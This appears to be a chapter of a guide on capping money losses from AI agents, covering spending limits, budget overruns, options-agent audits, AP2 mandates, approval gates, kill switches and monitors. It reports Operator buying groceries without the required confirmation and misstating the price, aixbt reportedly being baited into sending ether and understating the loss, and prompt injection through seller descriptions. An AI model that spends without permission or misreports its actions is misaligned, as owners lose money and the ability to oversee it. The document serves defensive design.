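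The rules themselves are then the weak point. Fireblocks recommends that two people approve any change, so that nobody can quietly raise a limit, and it warns that a mistaken rule or an overly broad allowlist can cause a permanent loss. Circle also lets owners block particular wallets and contracts, which is weaker than an allowlist because a thief can use a new address. These instructions, which each company wrote for its own products, are useful design examples but aren't evidence that the limits hold up under attack.

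A smart contract enforces its limit on the blockchain, so the owner doesn't have to rely on the agent's computer or a company's staff. The vaults in the memecoin tournament used this approach to let agents swap tokens but not withdraw them. But anyone can search a public contract for bugs, and a contract can't get dollar prices unless an outside program supplies them.

### Maximum reachable loss

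With the limits in place, an owner can calculate the most the agent could lose. The calculation assumes the agent does the worst thing its permissions allow, so the owner doesn't need to predict what it will do.

Suppose a wallet holds $5,000, and the harness lets the agent spend up to $500 in any rolling 24 hours. If something goes wrong and the owner takes 72 hours to discover it and stop the agent, the agent can lose at most $1,500, which is three days of spending at the limit.

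The total changes if the limit resets at midnight. If the fault begins at 11 p.m. on Monday and the owner stops the agent 72 hours later, at 11 p.m. on Thursday, the agent can spend $2,000, because those hours fall on four calendar days with a $500 limit each. It could also spend $1,000 within two hours, $500 just before midnight and $500 just after. A settings page might use "daily limit" for either rule, so the owner has to find out which one applies.

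In general, the most an agent can spend before discovery is the spending limit multiplied by a number of periods. For a rolling limit, that number is the time to discovery divided by the length of the period, rounded up. For a limit that resets on a schedule, it is one more than that. If the result is more than the balance, the balance is the maximum.

A per-transaction cap of $100 wouldn't change either total, because the agent could make five payments a day. Checking the account every 24 hours would cut the maximum loss under the rolling limit from $1,500 to $500 without restricting any legitimate purchase. An owner who doesn't check for ten days could lose the whole $5,000.

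The actual loss may be much smaller than the calculated loss. If an agent spends $1,500 on unwanted printers, for example, the owner still has the printers. The actual loss can also be larger, because the calculation includes only the money, permissions and time that the owner thought to count.

### Money and permissions that the calculation misses

An account's balance caps an agent's spending only if the account isn't topped up automatically. In *AI makes mistakes, too*, published in July 2026, Albergotti (2026) described returning from two weeks in Europe to find that OpenAI had been charging him $5 at a time, on some days more than 20 times. Albergotti, a technology editor at the news site Semafor, had asked OpenAI's Codex to revive an old project, and the agent had got stuck reviewing the same data repeatedly. His account bought another $5 of credit whenever it ran low, and he had never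 set a limit on these top-ups. He paid just under $500 and got no refund.

Each of those charges was small enough to pass almost any per-transaction cap. Fireblocks advises businesses to refill an agent's wallet on a schedule, which is safer than refilling it whenever it runs low. Each refill still adds to the total the agent can spend. If an owner restores a wallet to $500 every Monday, an agent that empties it each week can spend $2,000 in four weeks.

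On a blockchain, the extra money may come from strangers, because anyone can send tokens to a public address. An agent's existing tokens can also rise in price. Lobstar Wilde's holdings grew after its launch, as a later section describes. An owner who wants the balance to keep working as a spending limit has to move the surplus out.

Price changes affect the dollar value of limits as well as balances. A limit of 10,000 tokens a day allows $100 of spending when a token costs one cent and $5,000 when it costs 50 cents. Circle describes its spending limits in USDC, a token designed to stay at one dollar, but its wallets can also hold ether and many other tokens. It's worth testing whether the limit applies to ether before putting any in such a wallet.

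Blockchain programs usually store amounts as whole numbers of a token's smallest unit, so a limit of 500 USDC appears in the code as 500,000,000. A developer who gets the conversion wrong can set a limit thousands of times too high without noticing, because ordinary payments still go through.

A developer can set the wrong spending limit by misunderstanding the unit it is measured in. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) describes a library that limits what agents spend on model calls. The library counts money in "micro-cents" and defines one as $0.00001, which is a thousand times larger than a millionth of a cent. A developer who relied on the name would enter 500,000,000 for a $5 cap and get a $5,000 cap. Testing a payment slightly above the intended limit with pretend money would reveal the mistake.

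The calculation also has to include every credential the agent can reach, some of which may not appear in the agent's own logs. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, the developer found $453 in charges on the billing page. The charges weren't in the agent's logs because a separate program had made the paid calls, and Codex recorded only that it had run a script.

A spending limit only counts payments, but an agent or its owner can owe money before paying it, as Andon Labs does under its shop's lease. If an agent can sign contracts or order on credit, the owner has to cap those commitments separately.

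### Overspending on the model itself

An agent can run up a bill without buying anything, because its owner pays the model's provider for each call. To find complaints about this, Khan searched the fault reports of 21 projects for building agents on the code-sharing site GitHub, using words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept 110 of 167 candidates. Khan classes 63 of these as confirmed overruns. Most of the other 47 are requests for a missing spending limit or admissions by developers that their software lacks one.

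The catalogue can't show how common overruns are, because Khan selected projects partly because they had reported them. In a second group of 20 popular projects, selected without those search words, Khan found possible cases in 12. This suggests that the problem isn't confined to a few badly built programs, but the evidence is weaker, since one person classified the second group, mostly from the title and first comment of each report.

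Khan sorts the 110 entries into eight causes. The most common, with 27 entries, is the retry loop, in which an agent repeats a failing step and pays each time. In 22 cases, developers couldn't properly see what their agents were spending. Another 13 involve agents that sent more and more text to the model, 12 involve software with no overall budget, and 11 involve agents that passed work to other agents. The remaining 25 concern storage, images, or settings that the software ignored without warning. These counts are rough, because when a second person sorted the same entries, the two agreed only moderately, scoring 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

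In the largest reported loss, a single user lost about $2,150. Another user spent $235 in four days on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because the feature that condenses its history got stuck in a loop. Developers often fixed such faults within a day or two, but only after someone had lost money. Khan found no case in which anyone prevented an overrun before it cost money, but a catalogue of overruns would be unlikely to include one.

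Many of the projects limited the number of steps or turns, which is a poor substitute for a dollar limit because the cost of a step varies so much. In one report, a single call used up to two million tokens. Khan tested several of these limits on a task with a budget of about half a cent, and spending reached 1,395% of the budget in the worst case. Programs that tracked dollars kept spending closer to the budget, but they checked the total only after each call returned, so one call could still exceed it.

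The timing of the check matters even more when agents share a budget. In another of Khan's experiments, three agents shared 60 of the library's units, or about six hundredths of a cent. Each agent checked that its estimated cost of 31 units would fit, waited for the model's reply, and only then recorded what it had spent. All three made the check before any had recorded a cost, so they all went ahead and together spent 69 units. This happened in all 30 trials. Because the trials were nearly identical, the result shows that the fault is repeatable but doesn't show how often it occurs in practice.

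Purchases can go wrong in the same way. If a shared daily limit has $400 left, two agents that check it at the same moment could each spend $300. The usual remedy is to reserve the money before paying and let only one agent reserve at a time. When Khan did this, the first agent reserved 31 units, and the software refused the other two because a second reservation would have brought the total to 62. None of the 30 trials went over budget.

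Fireblocks recommends giving each agent its own wallet instead. This prevents the race between agents, and a thief who takes over one agent can't reach the others' money. The owner still has to add up the separate limits, since ten agents that can each spend $500 a day can together spend $5,000.

Khan's own fix, a library in the programming language Rust, makes the mistake hard to write. A program can hand a budget to an agent or split it into smaller budgets, but code that copies a budget, or uses it again after handing it over, won't compile. Before each call, the library reserves a high estimate of the cost and blocks the call if the estimate exceeds the remaining budget. After the call, it returns the unused amount to the budget.

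Khan acknowledges that the cap is ordinary arithmetic. For a single agent, a four-line Python counter using the same estimates did equally well. None of the 21 projects uses Rust as its main language, so most developers would gain more from adding reservations to their existing software.

High estimates also cause the library to refuse tasks before the budget is spent. In a trial with 40 tasks and a cap of five cents, it ran 22 tasks and refused 18, although it had spent only about four cents. Its estimates can also be too low for reasoning models, which produce hidden text before they answer. Providers charge for that text, and the setting that limits answer length may not cover it. For these models, Khan recommends relying first on the provider's own controls. This is a serious restriction, because developers use reasoning models for many of the long tasks on which agents overspend.

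### Positions that can lose more than the balance

Even a fixed balance and a correct daily limit don't cap the loss if an agent can take on obligations in the market, most clearly by selling options. An option is a contract that usually covers 100 shares. A put gives its buyer the right to sell the shares at a fixed price, called the strike, and a call gives its buyer the right to buy them at that price. Whoever sells the option collects a fee and has to trade at the strike if the buyer asks.

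Wang and Saxena work through an example. An agent sells a put with a strike of $100, buys a put with a strike of $95, and collects $1 per share overall. If the shares become worthless, the agent has to buy them at $100 but can sell them at $95. After the $1 fee it loses $4 per share, or $400. If it never buys the second put, it loses $99 per share, or $9,900. (In practice the loss would be slightly smaller, because the agent would save the cost of the second put.)

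Selling a put option with or without protection involves selling one contract and betting that the shares won't fall, so a cap on the number of contracts sold would allow either. The unprotected version makes more money on most days. Selling an unprotected call is even riskier, because the agent may have to buy the shares at any price to deliver them, so its potential loss has no limit.

People have also lost money this way. In 2018, a fund that had sold unprotected options on natural gas told about 290 clients that they had lost their entire balances and might owe more money.

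In an audit published in October 2026, Wang and Saxena examined whether options-trading agents have safeguards against such orders. They screened 765 GitHub repositories and found 215 that qualified, 129 of which had appeared in the two weeks around a single hackathon. They then examined 26 systems in detail: all eight broker interfaces for agents that they found, two academic systems, the seven qualifying open-source projects with at least 20 GitHub stars, and nine less popular projects chosen for variety.

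Each system was scored on 18 safeguards. A safeguard earned full marks only if something outside the model enforced it. It earned partial marks if it depended on an instruction to the model, if the user could leave it off, or if the agent could satisfy it by itself. The table shows how many systems earned full marks for each safeguard. Some rows are out of 22 because four of the systems give advice but can't place orders.

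| Safeguard enforced outside the model | Systems |
| --- | --- |
| A limit checked before each trade | 10 of 22 |
| Monitoring with a kill switch | 5 of 22 |
| Maximum loss calculated before the trade | 4 of 22 |
| Permissions no wider than the task needs | 3 of 26 |
| Limits across the whole portfolio | 3 of 26 |
| Rules for thinly traded options | 3 of 26 |
| Rules for options close to expiry | 3 of 26 |
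| Option statistics recalculated or checked | 3 of 26 |
| Checks on the tools the agent uses | 2 of 26 |
| Checks on what other agents tell it | 1 of 26 |
| Checks on third-party software | 1 of 26 |
| Verified news and text sources | 0 of 26 |
| Market data compared with a second source | 0 of 26 |
| Instructions kept separate from outside text | 0 of 26 |
| Protected memory | 0 of 26 |
| Rules for when a buyer exercises an option | 0 of 26 |
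| Stress tests | 0 of 26 |
| Testing against deliberate attacks | 0 of 26 |

Thirteen of the 26 systems, including six of the eight broker interfaces, allowed unlimited losses. Four of those 13 enforced a limit before each trade, but it capped the order size, which doesn't limit the loss on an unprotected call. For another six systems, the worst case was an obligation to trade shares at the strike price, which can still be expensive if the agent has to buy falling shares. One system could lose only what it paid for its options, and the remaining six couldn't cause a loss on their own.

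Seventeen systems could trade without a person's approval. Seven of these had an approval step, but the user could switch it off or the agent could complete it itself. For example, the broker tastytrade requires a trial run before each order, but the same agent can request the trial run and confirm the order. Two brokers ask the customer to approve every order and still allow an unlimited loss, so approval alone doesn't limit losses.

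The broker's rules often matter more than the agent's code. Alpaca, the broker behind the hackathon, rejects unprotected options from every customer, so agents trading there can't incur an unlimited loss even if their own software has no checks. An agent written for a different broker might not have this protection. It can also be hard to find out what a broker's rules are. Robinhood's support page describes agents as only buying options, but according to the documentation for its order tool, they can also sell certain protected ones.

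Among the systems in the audit, popularity was a poor guide to safety. The two systems with the most safeguards each enforced eight outside the model, but they had zero and three stars on GitHub. No broker interface enforced more than three safeguards.

Wang and Saxena's audit scored documents and code at one point in time and didn't attack any running agent, so a system may be safer or less safe in use than its score suggests. One person did the initial scoring, and a language model helped with the 13 systems added later. The researchers also found no public report of a real loss caused by an autonomous options agent, so the findings show what these systems would allow but not how often anything has gone wrong.

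They recommend that brokers calculate the worst possible loss on each order an agent submits, and reject the order if that loss is unlimited or above the owner's cap. Brokers already have most of the information they need, because they calculate how much money a customer must set aside for each position. The check has to cover each part of an order as well as the whole. If an agent sells one put and buys the protective put in a separate order, the second order may never go through, leaving a possible loss of $9,900 when the owner expected at most $400. One of the two best-guarded systems avoids this by submitting both parts as a single order.

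## Approval before a payment

A spending limit caps the cost of a bad purchase, but an agent can still buy the wrong thing for far less than the limit. To catch such a purchase before the money moves, an owner can add an approval gate, which holds an action until a person or a separate program permits it. The gate helps only if the approver can tell whether the owner would want the purchase.

### Authentication, authorisation and intent

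Suppose a woman tells an agent to buy ink for her printer and lets it spend up to $60 on her card at one office-supply shop. The agent orders a $48 cartridge there, but the cartridge fits a different printer.

The purchase passes authentication, which establishes who is making a request, because the card is the owner's and the agent is the one she set up. It also passes authorisation, which establishes what the requester may do, because $48 is under the cap and the shop is on the allowlist. It fails only on intent, because the owner wanted ink that fits and this ink doesn't.

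Software can check a password or a spending cap because someone has recorded the correct value in advance. But the owner may not have written down what she wants, or the agent may have misread what she wrote. She could turn part of her intent into a permission by listing the exact cartridge, but she would then be doing most of the agent's work herself.

PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* points out that today's authentication and authorisation models are designed for a person acting directly. When an agent clicks "buy", the click is much weaker evidence of what the person wants than their own click would be.

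### When to ask the owner

The most cautious arrangement is to require a person's approval for every payment, as Stripe's Link does. The printer's owner would then see the cartridge before paying for it, but she would catch the mistake only if she knew her printer's model number. The agent also couldn't buy anything while she was asleep. Jack Forestell, Visa's head of product and strategy, expects most early purchases by agents to need a person's approval, according to HuffPost Greece's *Συνεργασία OpenAI και Visa*.

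An owner can instead ask for approval only above a threshold, such as $100. This avoids many interruptions, but the ink order would go through without approval, and so would a large order split into small ones.

The owner can also approve a set of conditions in advance and let the agent buy later. A signed mandate is meant to let the seller and the card company check what she approved, since she won't be there to ask.

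### How a signed mandate works

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. In April 2026 it donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. The same month it released version 0.2, which Google says lets agents pay while the user is away.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* splits the user's permission in two. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the seller. A payment mandate covers how the agent may pay and goes to the companies that handle the money. Each mandate is "open" while it contains only conditions, and "closed" once it applies to a particular purchase. With the user away, a purchase goes as follows:

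1. The user gives the agent a task, such as buying a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. The agent repeats back what it thinks it should buy and drafts the open mandates.
2. A separate screen, called the Trusted Surface, shows the drafts to the user. AP2 doesn't allow a language model to run this screen. The user confirms, for example with a fingerprint, and the software signs the mandates. They include the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them.
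3. The user leaves. The agent later finds the shoes, and the seller sends it a signed copy of the cart.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that cart. They contain a hash, a short code calculated from the cart's contents, which will no longer match if anyone changes an item or a price.
5. The company that supplies the payment credential checks the purchase against the user's conditions. If it passes, the company gives the agent a credential for that payment.
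6. The seller makes its own check of the cart and the conditions, and its payment processor completes the charge. The agent receives signed receipts.

In the worked example in AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the user allows a payment of up to $200 to one shop within an hour. The agent closes the mandate 13 seconds later at $199. This meets every condition, though the user might have hoped to pay less.

If the user is present, the screen shows the seller's finished cart, and the signature covers the exact items and price. A seller that can't tell whether a cart meets the user's conditions can also require the user to come back and approve it.

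### What the signatures prove

Valid mandates are good evidence that a particular agent bought a particular cart under conditions that somebody approved. The approving signature may not be the user's, because AP2 also lets the company that provides the agent sign. In that case, the evidence is only as good as the company's process for getting the user's consent.

The signatures don't show that the conditions match what the user wanted. AP2 doesn't cover how the agent works out the task. If the agent drafts a mandate for the wrong cartridge and the printer's owner approves it without checking the number, every signature will be valid even though the cartridge won't fit.

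Some wishes are also hard to turn into conditions. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. Software can easily check the price, but a developer would have to define "close" in a way that software can test.

An attacker can interfere before anyone signs. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of AP2, notes that the signed mandates don't cover the catalogue data, tool results and messages that shaped them. A seller's false product description could lead the agent to choose poor goods, and the user would then sign a mandate that accurately records that choice.

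The amounts in AP2 can also be misread. AP2 defines the cap on a single payment in cents, but one of its examples gives the cap as 100.50. It doesn't specify the unit for a total budget, and the example is 1000.00. If one company's software writes a $1,000 budget in cents, as 100,000, and another's reads it in dollars, the agent can spend a hundred times what the user approved.

In a dispute, the mandates and receipts can show what the user and each company saw, but AP2 doesn't settle who bears the loss. In the Los Angeles Times' *Visa lets ChatGPT spend your money, promising new guardrails for AI shopping* (2026), Forestell said Visa will ask, as usual, whether the customer intended the purchase and whether the seller processed it correctly. He acknowledged a harder case, in which both did their part but "something happened in the middle". Visa is changing the data it collects to try to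 prevent this.

### Operator buys a dozen eggs

In February 2025 an OpenAI agent called Operator bought groceries for Geoffrey Fowler, a journalist who had asked it only to compare prices. He describes the purchase in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025). He asked Operator to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and gave it his address. He logged in to grocery services for it without thinking about the credit cards he had saved there.

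Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price. Operator switched to Instacart, another delivery service, and he walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. Operator had chosen eggs at $13.19 and added delivery, priority service, a tip and other fees, for a total of $31.43.

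Authentication succeeded because the login and the card were genuine. Fowler had never permitted a purchase, but Instacart's checkout could not have detected that, because his saved card let Operator pay. The only safeguard left was Operator's own confirmation step. OpenAI's rules required Operator to ask before any significant or irreversible action, including a purchase, but it didn't.

OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and said it was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", which suggests this wasn't the only time. It promised stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous requests, for which the model should ask by default. These changes may make missed confirmations rarer, but an agent that can pay without asking will sometimes do so. A $50 approval threshold wouldn't have stopped the purchase, because it was for less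 than that. Fowler could have prevented it by removing his saved cards.

OpenAI kept using confirmations in later products. ITPro's *Everything you need to know about OpenAI’s new agent for ChatGPT* reported at the agent's launch that ChatGPT agent, which absorbed Operator in July 2025, asked permission before consequential actions and refused bank transfers. Spur, a software vendor, says OpenAI has since replaced that agent with ChatGPT Work.

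Instant Checkout, a shopping feature that OpenAI retired in March 2026, used payment tokens. According to OpenAI, each token worked only for an amount and a seller that the user had permitted. This is safer than relying on the model to request approval, because the agent has no valid token without it. In June 2026 Visa announced that users would be able to link their cards to ChatGPT, with spending limits, required approval steps and approved sellers. If Visa or the card's issuer enforces these controls, they will still apply when the model makes a mistake.

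### A trading agent with and without approval

*AllPath* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes a trial of a trading agent that Zhang has run since August 2026. The agent trades on a paper account and also keeps a ledger that mirrors Zhang's real holdings. It can't trade those holdings, so Zhang has to place any approved order by hand.

Each night the agent reviews its day and proposes changes to its written trading strategies, such as a new price at which to sell. For two and a half weeks, Zhang had to approve every change before it took effect. For the next five weeks, the harness applied the nightly changes as soon as they passed its automatic checks, but Zhang still had to approve any change the agent proposed in chat.

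| Source of the proposals | Who or what approved them | Proposals | Applied | Rejected | Replaced by a newer draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nightly review, 11–27 August | Automatic checks, then Zhang | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Nightly review, 27 August–2 October | Automatic checks only | 56 | 56 | 0 | 0 |
| Chat, 27 August–2 October | Automatic checks, then Zhang | 57 | 53 | 1 | 3 |

The automatic checks confirmed, among other things, that nobody had edited the strategy since the agent drafted its proposal and that the agent wasn't widening its own permission to trade. They rejected nothing in either period. Both nightly proposals that Zhang vetoed concerned chip makers' shares. The agent had planned to buy after a fall, but prices had risen, so it proposed buying near the current price instead. Zhang expected the industry's shares to fall again and preferred to wait.

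Code could not have made this decision, because the proposals broke no rule. But the vetoes don't show that Zhang was right. Zhang and Li don't report the account's return, and Zhang recorded the reasons two to three weeks after the decisions.

Zhang's six approval decisions in August took a median of 8.8 hours, and one took more than three days because of a weekend. Without the approval gate, changes took effect within about two minutes. Orders that needed approval waited roughly 20 minutes to two hours, long enough for some prices to move back past the level that had triggered the order.

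After removing the gate, Zhang still corrected the agent, but later. The agent added 19 trading rules on its own during those five weeks, and Zhang removed 11 of them after a median of eight days. Some of those 11 may have been good rules that no longer suited the strategy. On an account with real money, though, a bad rule could have affected trades for a week before anyone looked at it.

Six faults reached the running system, and approval would not have caught the most instructive ones. For several days, all four live strategies were marked as drafts, so the software wasn't watching the prices at which it should have sold to limit a loss, yet every page displayed them as normal. Another time, the broker's system reported success without giving an order number, and the software recorded trades that had never happened. In a third case, the software displayed the time of an order as the time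 of the trade, a 17-hour error that misled Zhang.

Zhang found all three by hand. An approval gate acts only when the agent proposes something, so it can't catch a sale that should have happened but didn't.

Zhang and Li decline to call either arrangement safer. The market changed between the two periods, the money was pretend, and the only approver was one of the paper's authors. They also set the harness to restore the approval gate after a large loss, but none occurred, so this safeguard remains untested.

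### Approval by habit

A person who gets many reasonable requests may start approving them without reading. Zhang approved 53 of the 57 changes proposed in chat and 11 of the 12 share orders that came up for approval. Either a careful or a careless person could have produced these rates. The chat proposals came out of Zhang's own conversations with the agent, so Zhang had probably asked for many of them. Zhang was evidently paying some attention, having deleted 11 unwanted rules.

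A person who approves every request without reading it may still have a good record. If one request in 200 is a mistake, that person will make the right decision 99.5% of the time. A better test is to occasionally insert bad requests, which the harness is set never to carry out, and count how many the person approves. If the person approves many of them, the owner can send fewer requests for approval or replace some approvals with a firm limit.

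### Seeing more than the agent's summary

Even a careful person can be misled if the agent supplies all the information. Operator told Fowler that his eggs had cost $19.68, which was $11.75 too low. Fowler thinks the checkout page had hidden some of the fees from Operator. If Operator had asked for approval using that figure, he might have approved the wrong price. The supervising agent in Project Vend similarly accepted forged board minutes that the shop's agent had passed on.

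The remedy is to take the important facts from another source. In AP2, when the user is present, the items and price come from the cart that the seller signed. In AllPath, ordinary code fills in the approval screen and updates it each time someone opens it. In one sample order, a rule to buy $2,000 of AMD shares below $155 had triggered at $154.62, but the screen shows that the price has since risen 6.2% to $164.15. A person can see at a glance that the order no longer makes sense.

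The screen also has to show what approval would do now. Before release, an independent reviewer of AllPath's code found that approving an old proposal could have silently undone a newer change meant to limit losses. The software now compares the proposal with the current strategy when someone approves it, and does not apply it if anything has changed.

### Attacks on the approval channel

An intruder who gains control of the owner's screen can give the agent orders in the owner's name. On 18 March 2025, aixbt, a bot that comments on cryptocurrency markets, sent 55.5 ether to an attacker. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* values the loss at about $106,200.

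According to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025), the bot's maintainer said the attacker had broken into its dashboard and that the loss did not result from manipulating the agent. But Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K* quotes the bot as saying that it "got baited" into sending the money, and reports that it also seemed to understate the loss as 30 ether. The maintainer was better placed to know but had a reason to defend the agent, and The Block found no detailed technical account that would settle the question.

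If the maintainer is right, training the model to resist prompt injection would not have helped, because the orders came through a channel the agent was supposed to trust. The team paused the dashboard, changed servers and moved its keys. These steps deal with that intruder, but another intruder could do the same if dashboard access is still enough to send money.

AllPath sends approval links that each cover one decision, work only once and expire after 24 hours, which limits the damage if a link is stolen. Someone who intercepts a link can approve that proposal but can't log in or create another proposal. The owner also has to keep the links away from the agent, because an agent that reads its owner's messages could use a link to approve its own request. A fingerprint check on a separate device makes it harder for the agent to do this.

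For large payments, an owner can require a second approval from an account that the dashboard can't control. A spending cap at the service that signs payments would have limited the aixbt theft whether the attacker broke into the dashboard or fooled the agent, as long as nobody could raise the cap from that dashboard.

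## Stopping an agent and getting money back

Once a bad payment has passed the spending limits and any approval gate, the owner can only stop the agent from making another and try to recover the money. The owner stops the agent with a kill switch, a control outside the agent that ends its ability to act. A complete stop can take five separate actions.

### What a kill switch has to do

Suppose an agent trades shares through a broker. It has bought 300 shares in a company, placed an order for another 200 if the price falls to $40, and started a second program that watches for bargains. The owner discovers that the agent has misread the company's accounts and shuts down the program that runs the agent.

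The agent makes no more decisions, but the broker still has the order for 200 shares. If the price reaches $40 overnight, the broker will buy them for $8,000. The second program may keep placing orders, much as the program Codex wrote ran up charges that didn't appear in Codex's own logs. The owner still holds 300 shares that may be losing value.

| Action | What it stops | What can still cost money |
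| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop the process | New decisions by the agent | Orders already placed, programs the agent started, automatic restarts |
| Revoke the credential | New payments and orders made with it | Earlier orders, a second credential |
| Cancel pending orders | Trades and purchases that haven't gone through | Orders that go through before the cancellation arrives |
| Freeze the account | Most new payments and trades, whichever program requests them | Payments already on their way, falling prices |
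| Close open positions | Further losses from price changes | The cost of selling in a hurry |

The order of these actions matters. Revoking the credential first works well here, because it blocks the agent, the second program and any copy of either that uses the same key. But the owner then needs a separate login to cancel the order for 200 shares. Freezing the account too early may prevent the owner from selling anything. Selling usually comes last, because a rushed sale can bring a low price. In the small token pool described earlier, selling 500,000 tokens at once brought in a third less than the quoted price.

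The steps for stopping an agent depend on the type of account. On a blockchain, the owner has to move the remaining funds instead of revoking the key. A shopping agent has no positions to close, but it may have started subscriptions that will charge the card next month.

### The cost of a slow stop

An owner can estimate the total loss with a simple formula:

loss = spending rate × (detection time + decision time + execution time) + cost of unwinding

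Suppose a faulty agent spends $200 a minute. Its owner takes 12 minutes to notice, 5 to decide to stop it and 1 to do so. In those 18 minutes the agent spends $3,600. Reversing the purchases adds costs such as return postage and cancellation fees. This calculation counts all the money spent as lost, so any refund reduces the total. If the agent trades shares, much of the money is still held in them, and the main loss may come from selling them.

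In this example, a faster button that cut the execution time from a minute to a second would save less than $200, while halving the detection time would save $1,200.

The five minutes spent deciding cost $1,000 if the fault is real. The owner could avoid this loss by stopping the agent first and investigating afterwards, but a false alarm would then interrupt useful work. If an interruption costs $300 and the chance of a real fault is p, waiting costs p × $1,000 on average and stopping at once costs (1 − p) × $300. Stopping at once is cheaper when p is above about 23%, so the owner doesn't need to be sure of a fault before stopping the agent.

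The formula assumes that money leaves steadily. If the agent sends its whole $5,000 balance in one payment, stopping it a minute later saves nothing. Even instant detection may be too late on a blockchain that makes payments final in a fraction of a second. The owner needs a control that acts before the payment goes out, such as a per-transaction cap or a delay. If a signing service holds every payment above $500 for an hour and alerts the owner immediately, an owner who needs 18 minutes to respond can still cancel the payment. But the agent then can't make urgent payments above $500.

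### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The best-documented failure to stop an automated trading system happened on 1 August 2012, when a program at Knight Capital, an American broker, sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, sets out what went wrong. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings. The program had no language model, but Knight's staff, like the owner of a faulty agent, had to notice the fault, decide what to do and cut the program off from the market.

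The program split each customer's order into smaller orders and sent them to exchanges. It still contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg was supposed to stop sending small orders once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter used to trigger that stop, and didn't retest Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight wrote code to replace Power Peg, but the new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

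Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, starting on 27 July. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight didn't require anyone to check the work. The New York Stock Exchange program that needed the new code didn't open until 1 August, so the fault probably couldn't have shown up earlier in the staged rollout. Seven servers handled the program's first orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its check for when to stop no longer worked.

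Knight had a warning more than an hour before the market opened. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that included the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When trading began at 9:30, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen didn't show the limit or raise alerts, couldn't stop orders, and lagged when trading was busy. Staff therefore seem to have spent most of the 45 minutes diagnosing the fault and deciding what to do while the program kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused those servers to run Power Peg as well.

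The program made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it didn't own. On average, each minute of trading added almost $150 million of unwanted positions and eventually cost about $10 million. The loss was about 7% of the positions' value, so nearly all of it was the formula's cost of unwinding.

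The SEC concluded that Knight's technical staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. A rule to disconnect whenever that account passed its limit would have let them stop the orders first and then look for the cause. If passing the limit had stopped the program automatically, nobody would have had to decide whether to disconnect it.

Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend test after the market opened on Monday. Knight fixed that system but didn't check whether its other systems could send bad orders. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay a $12 million penalty for the 2012 failure, less than 3% of what the failure had cost the firm.

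### Monitoring while an agent works

A second program can watch an agent and detect its mistakes sooner. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, part of its developer documentation, describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions while the agent works. The system checks whether the agent is interpreting the user's instructions properly when the consequences could be serious, such as when the agent transfers sensitive data or makes destructive changes. If the system finds a possible problem, it can stop the conversation.

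OpenAI warns that monitoring "can miss issues or flag legitimate activity", and advises developers to keep requiring human approval for consequential actions. Because monitoring runs alongside the agent, an action may be complete before the system flags it, and stopping the conversation doesn't undo the action.

Whether the system can stop an agent depends on how the developer connects to OpenAI's models. The company's Responses interface has optional features that help OpenAI recognise successive requests as one conversation. If a developer uses one of these, the system can block the conversation from continuing. Without them, it can only send alerts, and only to developers who have set up a way to receive them. The system doesn't cover requests through another interface, Chat Completions, so a developer could switch to it for an unrelated reason and lose the automatic stop.

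The developer's harness also has to stop when OpenAI blocks a request. The harness receives an error, and if it treats this as an ordinary network fault, it may retry the request or carry on with payments the model has already asked for. OpenAI tells developers to stop sending actions and to have a person compare what the agent did with what they wanted. It also cautions that an alert marked as paused shows only that OpenAI has registered a block, so the developer still has to check that the agent has stopped.

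In the earlier example, a monitor that spotted the fault in one minute and automatically stopped the agent in another minute would cut the spending from $3,600 to $400. An alert sent to an inbox that nobody reads, as at Knight, would save nothing. The monitor may also miss some faults, so later audits are still useful, even though OpenAI took 91 days to find the test-network payment.

### Automatic shutdown for agents with wallets

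An automatic stop is especially useful on a blockchain, where no bank or card company can reverse a bad payment. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey first published in June 2026, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues argue that agents there need safeguards that work while they run, because an agent gets a bad reputation only after it has done harm. They recommend combining spending caps with circuit breakers, which automatically suspend an agent's permissions if it spends unusually fast or departs from its declared behaviour. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* also proposes pausing or revoking an agent's authority after a severe anomaly, and referring payments to a person if the recipient is new or the amount is unusual.

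A circuit breaker works like a spending limit, but once it trips, the agent can't spend anything until a person restores its permissions. Suppose the breaker trips when an agent tries to spend more than $500 in ten minutes. An agent spending $200 a minute would reach $500 in two and a half minutes and then be stopped. Under a rolling limit of the same size, it could resume spending as its earlier payments dropped out of the ten-minute window, and could spend $3,000 in an hour.

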